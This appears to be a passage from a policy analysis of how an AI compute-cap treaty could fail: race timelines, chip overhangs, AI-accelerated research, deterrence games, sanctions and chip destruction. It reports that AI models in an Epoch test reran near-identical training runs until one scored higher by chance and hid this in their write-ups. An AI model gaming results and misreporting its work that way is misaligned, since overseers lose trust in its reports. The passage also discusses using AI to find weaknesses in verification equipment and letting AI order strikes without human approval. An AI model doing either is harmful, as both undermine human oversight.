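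The follower loses because most of its early speed came from copying, and a developer in front has nobody to copy. From month 12 it relies on its own research alone, which runs at 0.131 times the leader's full pace at the same capability and date. The leader restarts with 64 times its original compute, which makes its research eight times as fast.

The sums are short. At any given capability, the pace of research doubles every 12 months, so the research that a full-speed leader can do between months s and t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 2^(s/12). Covering the whole scale takes 18 months from the start of the pause, which is 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83 units. A leader that restarts at month 36 therefore finishes when

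2^(t/12) = 2^(36/12) + 1.83 = 9.83,

which gives t = 39.6. The follower works at 0.131 of that rate, so it needs 1.83/0.131, or about 14 units, counted from month 12. Alone, it would finish at about month 48. By month 36 it has covered only a fifth of the scale, and the leader passes it shortly before month 38. On these figures, the leader could have stayed idle until almost month 46 and still finished first.

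Gan's main follower is an extreme case, since its own research matches what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. China has about a tenth of American compute in Plan A's pre-deal figures. The same method gives results for stronger followers, each of which starts six months behind and cheats from the first day. The lower three copy nothing, and the leader never copies from a follower that has passed it.

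| Follower | Month in which it passes the halted leader | Latest month in which the leader can restart and still finish first |
|---|---|---|
| Main example, mostly diffusion | 12.0 | 45.9 |
| A tenth of the leader's compute | 11.3 | 30.7 |
| Half the leader's compute | 6.0 | 13.4 |
| Equal compute | 4.4 | 4.4 |

A head start matters most between rivals with similar stocks of chips. A leader with ten times the follower's chips can wait another 19 months after losing first place before it has lost the race, and one with twice the chips can wait about seven months. Countries with equal compute have no such margin because neither can outpace the other, so whichever is in front when both are running stays in front.

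### Why chips might compound

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, calls compute the most important ingredient for developing AI. It argues that talent, data and better algorithms also matter, but are of little use without enough chips. Finding better algorithms takes compute too, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements, which let it get more out of every chip. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as AI systems do more of the research.

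The paper cites an analysis of company roadmaps which projects that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese developers call the chip shortage a chief constraint. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion because the tighter export controls it wants would hold back some of its competitors. The executives don't share that interest, though they may hope their statements will persuade someone to sell them chips.

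Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers are seven months behind on average, though they should be years behind if chips decide the race. Anthropic attributes the small lag to their talented researchers, their ways around the export controls, and their training of models on the output of American ones. This fits Gan's example quite well. Copying can keep a follower with few chips close behind the leader, but it can't put the follower far ahead. A small gap between finished models is weak evidence that chips don't matter, because it may show only that following closely is easy.

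A cap keeps a developer with a larger stock of chips from fully using that advantage. The advantage remains when the cap ends, and if stocks have grown in the meantime, both sides will race much faster.

### How stored chips shorten the race

Forethought's essay on Plan A works out how much faster an intelligence explosion might be if chips accumulated during the deal. Its arithmetic has four steps:

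1. Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to the start of 2033, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Three years make 2.1 orders, or 126-fold, which Forethought rounds to 100-fold.
2. One more year at that rate and six at about 0.2 orders a year add 1.9 orders by 2040. That is 79-fold, which also rounds to 100-fold.
3. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase therefore makes it 5 × 5, or 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it 625 times as fast.
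4. An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra chips takes 365/25, or 14.6 days, in 2033. In 2040 it takes 365/625, or 0.58 days, which is about 14 hours.

The arithmetic is correct, and the rounding changes the result little because the two errors nearly cancel. The planners' range for the later years, 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, matters more because it puts the 2040 figure anywhere from about five hours to a day and a half.

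The assumptions are much less certain than the arithmetic. The fivefold rule is a judgment, and Forethought applies it across four orders of magnitude, far beyond anything developers have observed. Gan's square-root rule gives a speed-up of only 3.2 times for each tenfold increase. Under that rule, the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and three and a half days in 2040, which would still give a government little time to act.

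A second assumption is that nothing else slows the work. A training run adjusts a model in many steps, each starting from the result of the previous one, so adding chips can shorten it only so far. Experiments in laboratories and factories would be slower still, though an explosion driven by software might not need them. Fourteen hours looks like a lower bound produced by a formula, and the two-week figure is easier to believe.

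The calculation also assumes that one project gets the whole increase in the world's chips. American compute would grow less than the world total, because the American share falls from 80% to 35% in the scenario. If a single American project held that whole share, its compute would have grown about 4,400-fold by 2040, and its year would shrink to about 25 hours. It would need the declared data centres to do this. A covert project that had hidden its chips before the deal would gain nothing from chips that inspectors had counted since the deal, so Forethought's two weeks and Plan A's ten years apply to different kinds of violator.

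Finally, the year-long explosion at the start is an assumption. Forethought points out that without a deal, a shortage of compute might prevent a software-driven explosion. In that case, the chips that built up under a deal could make one possible.

### A shorter race makes small leads count

More chips speed up everyone who has them, so an overhang does not by itself favour the side that moves first. It does reduce how much calendar time a project saves by having more chips than its rival. Suppose two projects begin with equal AI and methods, but one has ten times the other's chips. If the fivefold rule also applies between projects, the one with fewer chips takes five times as long and can win only if it starts early enough to make up the difference.

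| Start of the race | Time needed by the project with more chips | Time needed with a tenth as many | Head start that would cancel the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accumulated chips | 1 year | 5 years | 4 years |
| 2033 | 14.6 days | 73 days | 58 days |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 2.9 days | 2.3 days |

The ratio of chips is the same in every row. A four-year head start is close to impossible against a government that is paying attention. Two months is about as long as a government might take to confirm a suspicion, and two days is a very short lead.

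By 2040 in Plan A's scenario, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would also have narrowed. With 1.75 times China's compute, the United States would be about one and a half times as fast under the fivefold rule, and a Chinese project could cancel that advantage with a head start of about seven hours. The exact figure is unreliable, but it is clear enough that the race depends more on who moves first when more chips have accumulated before a cap fails.

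Forethought adds that this could make the pause unstable. A government that believes its rival could finish in a week has a reason to go first, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

### How fast AI is already making AI research

The two sides of this dispute make different assumptions about AI systems' own research. An early lead should grow if that research already speeds up further research, but a limited supply of chips should slow the research if it needs large numbers of experiments.

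The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually deep access to the work of a leading company. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the remaining increase in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from rising further.

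Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR also warns that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, uses the result to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher:

- A model's capability depends on both its training compute and the quality of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
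- Better algorithms need both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so the researchers must get four to nine times as much done.
- Each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at about tenfold, close to the roughly 12-fold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

These steps give some support to each side. Making researchers ten times as productive only doubled the company's progress, which suggests that the supply of chips strongly limits how fast it can move. Yet if better AI keeps making researchers faster, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, and a developer a few months ahead at that point would be very hard to catch.

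The doubling may owe more to chips than METR's figures imply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for that cuts AI's own share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The argument uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

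Ten times the labour with the same chips then gives 3.5 times the progress, while ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress. A rival with equally good researchers and a tenth of the research compute would work at a little over a third of the leader's speed. If AI systems did all the research, however, the labour would also depend on chips, and the same rival would work at about a tenth of the leader's speed. So automation could shorten the race and make it harder for a country with few chips to win.

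Economists have not settled whether research labour can stand in for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. If they are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without more of the other, a large increase in AI researchers soon leaves too little compute for their experiments, and the intelligence explosion stalls. If they are substitutes, the explosion can continue, provided AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The paper fitted two models and got opposite answers, with strong substitutes in one and strong complements in the other.

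### What AI researchers cannot yet do alone

Anthropic's speed-up came from people and AI working together, and AI has done worse in tests where it had to do the whole job alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips.

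GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, improved on the starting point, apparently by adapting known methods. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its version trained more slowly, and at equal running time the figure was 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups.

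Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still fell short of its result. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two more case studies in which agents fell short, and notes that most tests of AI research cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

If a cap collapsed now, the race would therefore be among teams of people with very good tools. A violator would need experienced staff and plenty of chips, and could not leave an AI on a small hidden cluster to improve itself. This may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant skills were advancing fast and becoming harder to measure. Governments would have trouble telling when the race had changed, particularly if the best models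 were secret.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial of how much a better model speeds up its users' work. Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, each with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

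If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in Cotra's estimate, a 1.8-fold gain in labour speeds up software progress about 1.3-fold. Having 1.8 times as much experiment compute would have the same effect. The 1.8-fold figure comes from a pilot with one narrow task, and research as a whole could see a larger or smaller gain. Still, having the better model looks like a modest advantage compared with a tenfold difference in chips, though it would outweigh a small difference.

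### What a temporary lead could be used for

A lead is decisive if it lets the leader keep rivals from ever catching up, whether by reaching superintelligence first, using force, or disabling their programmes. Forethought calls this a decisive strategic advantage and fears that a project which secretly reached superintelligence within a week would have one. Nobody knows how much smaller a lead could be and still be decisive.

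Gan recognises that the example's result depends on what counts as decisive. If it means reaching the final milestone first, cheating doesn't give the follower a decisive advantage, because the leader still gets there first. Cheating helps the follower only if the 26 months in front are valuable in themselves. The size of a decisive lead also affects how long an agreement between equal countries can last. In Gan's model of monitoring costs, such an agreement cannot start if a six-month lead is decisive. It can last until month 12.4 if the lead has to be 12 months, and until month 22.8 if it has to be 18.

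Cyberattack is probably the quickest use of a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Mythos Preview, that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. It also thinks a government could deploy a new military capability, such as better coordination of drone swarms, within weeks.

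For a follower in Gan's position, the best target would be the leader's chips, because the leader wins that race only by switching on a huge stock of compute at month 36. The follower's two-year lead would give it ample time to try to sabotage the leader's data centres, or to steal the leader's plans and delay the restart. If it succeeded, its temporary lead could become a lasting one.

Defenders can use the same tools. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But a country that had kept to the cap would be defending itself with an older model than the attacker's. It might be better protected by the risk to the attacker, since an attack could expose the violation and bring the leader back into the race early, or provoke a military response.

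Other uses of a lead take longer. Anthropic expects advanced AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a country might use a lead in AI to reduce its disadvantage in chips. But it would still have to build and equip factories, and a lead of a few months is unlikely to be enough for that unless AI had already transformed manufacturing. Anthropic expects a continuing contest, not a race with a finish line, and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would be enormously valuable in it.

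### How this bears on the four endings

A leader with far more chips can still win after discovering that the follower has cheated. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and the leader discovered the violation after a year, the leader would already be slightly behind but would have more than 18 months to restart and still finish first. With equal compute, the leader would have lost the race seven months before the discovery. A violator that could use a large overhang might finish before anyone had agreed that it was cheating.

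An announced withdrawal lets every party start on the same day, so the outcome depends mostly on who has more chips. This holds only if the other parties use the notice period to prepare. Once chips have accumulated on the scale that Forethought describes for 2033, a government that was still deliberating two months after the withdrawal took effect could lose to a rival with a tenth of its compute.

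When a compute cap erodes gradually, the laxer country builds up a head start over years. It will probably lose that lead soon after the limits stop binding if it has far fewer chips than the stricter country, but it could keep the lead if it has about as many.

A larger stock of chips matters most after an agreed expiry, because no developer has a head start if all may resume at the same time. A staggered restart would give some developers a head start. If national safety reviews finished a week apart, the gap would hardly affect a race lasting a year, but it could decide a day-long race in 2040.

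## Whether compliant states restart, punish or destroy chips

A violator keeps its head start only while other states don't respond. A state that has kept to the compute cap can restart its own large training runs, punish the violator, destroy the chips that would be used in a race, or wait. Its choice depends partly on how sure it is that somebody has cheated, and partly on whether it would rather let the violator stay ahead than race to catch up.

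### What a government gains by restarting

Gan models the decision as a game between two governments, each of which either pauses or advances. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

| What happens | Payoff to the government |
|---|---|
| It advances and its rival never answers | 3.2 |
| Both governments pause | 2.5 |
| Both governments race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

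These numbers come from a few assumptions. A government values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and two governments that both pause or both race each get half the control. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A shared pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each government, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1.0. A government that advances while its rival pauses takes all the control and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. The rival gets only survival, for a payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2, or 0.6.

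Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

Once a government learns that its rival is advancing, its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it doesn't. Restarting wins back control worth 2, which the government has a 60% chance of surviving to use, for an expected gain of 1.2. It loses 0.6 to additional development and 0.2 to a 20-percentage-point increase in the risk of not surviving. The government therefore restarts, and a rival that understands these payoffs will expect it to.

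This result depends on the assumption that the government expects to get half the control. With the other assumptions unchanged, the gain from restarting is 2.4 times the share the government expects, so a government that expected less than a third would rather wait. The weaker country is therefore less likely to restart in response to a violation, so a leader that cheats risks less than a follower that cheats.

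### Why a one-in-three chance of detection can deter

In this game, a secret violator gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if somebody does. If q is the chance of a timely finding, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. That falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when q is about 32%. If q is higher than that, a government that compares these averages has no reason to cheat, even though a violation could still succeed up to 68% of the time.

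Raising the chance of detection costs money. Gan measures monitoring by m, the number of findings per month that it would produce on average during a violation. Over a response window of w months, the chance of at least one finding is

q = 1 − e^(−mw),

so a 32% chance requires mw to be about 0.383. When the pause begins, the window equals the follower's 12-month catch-up time, and m has to be 0.032. That is one finding every 31 months on average, which sounds feeble but is enough to deter.

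Each government pays 27m for monitoring. The most it will pay is 1.5, which is how much more a shared pause is worth to it than a race, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that level the window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. As chips accumulate, the follower's catch-up time shrinks, falling below the critical window at month 18.9. By month 24 enough monitoring would cost 1.8, leaving the pause worth only 0.7 to each government, so both would rather race.

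The date moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A restart takes one month | 14.8 |
| A restart takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
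| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot begin |

Each month that a restart takes shortens the agreement by about four months. Keeping a research team together therefore prepares a government for a collapse and also makes one less likely. The agreement ends sooner in the 55% case because a follower that expects to do badly in a race gains less from the pause and has more to gain by cheating.

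Governments may want a better chance of catching violations than the 32% standard, which is only enough to remove a rival's incentive to cheat. That standard is affordable only because it assumes that the rival calculates correctly and accepts the result. A leader who thought the inspectors were incompetent, or who had promised voters to win the race, might cheat anyway. But to have a 90% chance of catching a violation within 12 months, each government would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

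Gan says that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. Racing is also stable in the game, because neither government wants to pause alone if it expects the other to race. The game therefore shows that a threat to restart can sustain a pause under some conditions, but it doesn't predict that governments would meet them.

### When a government fears the race too much to join it

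The game assumes lower catastrophe risks than the scenario Gan uses for the other figures. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3% if both countries complete a 36-month pause. With an 80% risk, the expected value of half the control is only 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 that restarting adds to development costs. The leader would therefore rather wait than restart, and because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring could deter it from breaking the pause.

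The threat becomes credible at month 6.1, once safety research during the pause has made a race easier to survive. Until then, something else would have to sustain the agreement. After that, the agreement can last until month 10.4 at the usual monitoring cost.

Lower risks cause a different problem, because the government would gain less from avoiding a race. If full-speed development without a rival had a 25% chance of catastrophe, instead of the 75% in the main scenario, a race between the two countries would have a 28% chance. The government would be willing to restart from the first day, but it would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

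A government that wanted a cap because it thought superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to answer a violation by building superintelligence too, so it would have to stop the violator. Scher (2025) contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft treaty. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builder along with everyone else.

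### Sanctions, inspections and force

MIRI's draft sets short deadlines for disputes. A state that suspects another of cheating notifies it and the governing council. The suspected state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. If the council acted at once, inspectors could enter the building about a week after the first complaint.

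The council might not act immediately. The United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either could presumably block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country and requires both sides to approve the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues' draft lets a state act despite the veto if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the limits. The state may then take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If it uses force, it must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or overthrow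 a government. The council reviews the action only after it has begun.

All parties promise in advance not to treat a measured action of this kind as aggression. Most arms treaties leave such terms unstated, but Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think a clear threat deters better. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case the attackers were much stronger than their target. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that a treaty would keep either from fighting back if the other bombed its data centres.

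Punishment also cannot undo what a violator has learned. In the running example, with constant research speeds, a follower that cheats from the first day has closed 69% of the gap after six months. If the leader then destroyed the follower's data centres and stayed paused, it would keep first place, with a smaller lead in models and a much larger lead in chips. Sanctions alone would do less, because the follower would keep the chips it already had. If the leader had cheated instead, a strike on its data centres could immediately leave the follower with more compute than the leader.

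### Sabotage without a treaty

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that would rely on sabotage even without a signed agreement. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and modelled it on mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would strike back. A state that tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They also suggested building data centres far from cities, opening them to some outside scrutiny, and announcing the steps by which a conflict would escalate.

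According to Longterm Wiki, supporters say that this describes the world as it already is and could serve as scaffolding for a later agreement. It lists four concerns from critics at MIRI, the research organisation RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy:

- A state may be unable to see how far a rival's project has got.
- Nobody has said exactly what would justify an attack.
- Sabotage could escalate into a wider war.
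- AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make the comparison unreliable.

One such difference is that a nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate afterward, when it would have little doubt that the attack had happened. A government relying on sabotage has to strike before its rival succeeds, based on an estimate of how close the rival is. If it waits for certainty, the rival may be too strong to stop.

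A compute cap would help with the first two concerns while it lasted. Inspectors would know what large data centres were doing, and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a much clearer threshold than "sole control of the most powerful AI". If a violator expelled the inspectors, its rivals would lose much of that knowledge just when they were deciding whether to attack. The danger of escalation would remain with or without a cap.

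### How both sides would destroy their new chips

Plan A tries to make destruction less warlike by arranging it in advance. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says one of the plan's four principles is to make progress reversible, which means that the data centres built under the deal should be destroyed if the deal ends.

Under Plan A, the United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, which it could not defend against China, and China would put its own in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If either country found that the other had broken the deal, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Since the sites are in third countries, it could do this without bombing the other's territory.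 The owner could also wreck its own equipment as it left, so that the rival would gain nothing by seizing it.

These arrangements would not threaten the chips each country keeps in cold storage, which are held in pre-deal proportions. If both countries lost all their other chips in 2040, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would go from 35:20 back to 80:8 on Forethought's figures, so the United States would have ten times China's compute instead of 1.75 times.

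American research would again run about three times as fast as China's, though both would be much slower than before. If the reserves together equalled the world's compute before the deal, an American project would lose the 4,400-fold growth in its country's compute, and an intelligence explosion that would have taken about a day would again take about a year.

The old balance returns only if nearly all the new chips are destroyed, because they would far outnumber the reserves. The table keeps the same assumption about the reserves and uses Forethought's rounded figure of 10,000-fold growth in the world's compute by 2040.

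| New chips that survive | American compute relative to China's |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1.75 times |
| None | 10 times |
| 1% in each country | 1.8 times |
| 1% of America's, none of China's | About 450 times |
| 1% of China's, none of America's | One twenty-fifth |

If every new American chip were gone, China could match the United States by keeping about 0.04% of its own. Larger reserves would make the outcome depend less on a few surviving chips, but would also leave more chips for a race.

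Even complete destruction would restore only the balance in chips. China would still have the published methods, and Forethought notes that it would most likely have reached the frontier of chip technology too.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Forethought doubts that governments would detect a violation quickly enough. A delay of several days could be too long if accumulated chips had shortened an intelligence explosion to a week. Even halfway through the explosion, the violator could copy its model's parameters and its best methods to a safe place before losing the data centres, which would put it ahead in the race to rebuild. A violator might also corrupt the verification equipment beforehand, perhaps by using millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses. Forethought suggests that all AI systems should have safeguards against helping with such a search.

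80,000 Hours estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large, declarable sites and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. These estimates suggest that finding chips is feasible, but a violator using declared chips would not need to hide them. Inspectors would have to notice within hours that the chips were doing forbidden work, and nobody has yet built a system that can reliably do that.

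Destruction might also take too long. A violator could disable the remote shutdown in secret, disrupt its rival's armed forces, and fly in troops to defend the data centres. Forethought would therefore keep each country's forces well away from its own sites. Destroying a violator's compute gets harder when a third party reaches the frontier. If Europe put some data centres within American reach and others within China's, the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute alone. It would have to rely on China to destroy the rest, and China might prefer to join Europe in a race.

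Forethought's biggest worry is that a government might be able to destroy the chips but decide not to. Fear of retaliation, which deters countries from launching nuclear attacks, could also deter them from enforcing the deal, because China would know that if it destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, or the violator could quickly rebuild, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy. Companies would lobby hard against this destruction. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, when far less was at stake.

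The planners argue that both countries would return, without a war, to a balance they had already lived with. They chose sites close to the rival because they think more distant ones would tempt governments to fight over the data centres or leave them standing. A government would also have less reason to cheat if it expected to lose its new chips. This argument is persuasive if both governments still believe that a fast intelligence explosion would probably end in disaster. If one of them has come to think it could win safely, it would see destroying its own industry as a huge sacrifice that also gave up its chance to win.

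The change in the compute ratio gives the United States more reason than China to carry out the threat to destroy the new chips. If China cheats, destruction would restore the United States' tenfold advantage, which gives it some reason to act. If the United States cheats, destruction would take China from having more than half as much compute as its rival to having a tenth as much. Under Gan's payoffs, a government joins a race only if it expects at least a third of the control. If control followed each country's share of their combined chips, China could expect 36% with the new chips and 9% without them, so it would be just willing to race before the destruction and unwilling afterwards. Real governments don't decide by such calculations, but they would notice which of them lost more.

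A government's response also depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. It restarts if it thinks a race is survivable and destroys the chips if it doesn't. A state could be most confident of getting away with a violation when its rival is too frightened to race but not frightened enough to wreck its own economy by destroying the chips.

### Clear proof and contested evidence

A compliant state has the most options when there is clear proof of a violation. If inspectors find a forbidden training run at a declared site, or engineers defect with the records, the state can restart without taking the blame for ending the cap. Its allies would probably join sanctions.

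Most evidence would be less clear than in Gan's game, where every finding is true and public. If the rival really is advancing, restarting raises the government's payoff in the game from 0.6 to 1.0, a gain of 0.4. If the alarm is false, an open restart would probably turn a working pause into a race and lower the payoff from 2.5 to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. By these payoffs, the government should restart only if it thinks the chance of a real violation is above 1.5/1.9, or about 79%.

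That standard is hard to meet with satellite images and one informant. A violator that hid only part of its work could offer innocent explanations for the rest, keep its rival in doubt, and gain ground while officials argued. The standard would presumably be higher for a strike or the destruction of chips, because a mistake would do more harm.

People may also explain away an alarm even when the evidence is good. In many of the hypothetical failures in Plan A's appendix, the monitoring works but the people in charge do not act on it. Regulators defer to the companies they supervise. Officials accept weak arguments that a system is safe because they want their programme to succeed. One national leader decides it is time to move ahead and dares everyone else to stop him. Mutual destruction might remove the benefit of a deliberate violation, but officials may still read an ambiguous report dishonestly,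 particularly if an honest reading would oblige their government to destroy much of its own economy.

Forethought suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, governments let highly reliable AI systems detect violations and bomb the data centres without asking a person. This would remove the delay of human approval and make the threat more credible, but people would lose their last chance to notice a false alarm. Governments would also have to trust AI systems with military force, even though the treaty exists because they don't yet trust AI systems.

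### Lawful exit and slow drift

If a state announces its withdrawal, the other states don't have to prove a violation before restarting their chips. Punishing the withdrawing state is harder to justify because it has broken no promise, although MIRI's draft would still allow punishment.

Plan A calls for the new chips to be destroyed whenever the deal breaks down, so an open withdrawal could also trigger their destruction. Detection would not be an obstacle, because the rival could stop sending the messages that keep the chips running. But the departing state would know the date in advance and could use the time to disable the shutdown system or prepare to defend its sites. The same uneven incentives would make an American exit less likely than a Chinese one to end in destruction.

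Slow erosion of the cap is the least likely to provoke any of these responses. Scher and colleagues allow only necessary and proportionate force, and a disputed exemption or a cluster slightly over the limit would not justify bombing a data centre, let alone destroying most of the economy. The stricter state would more probably match its rival's concessions, and so restart gradually, while both countries kept all their new chips.
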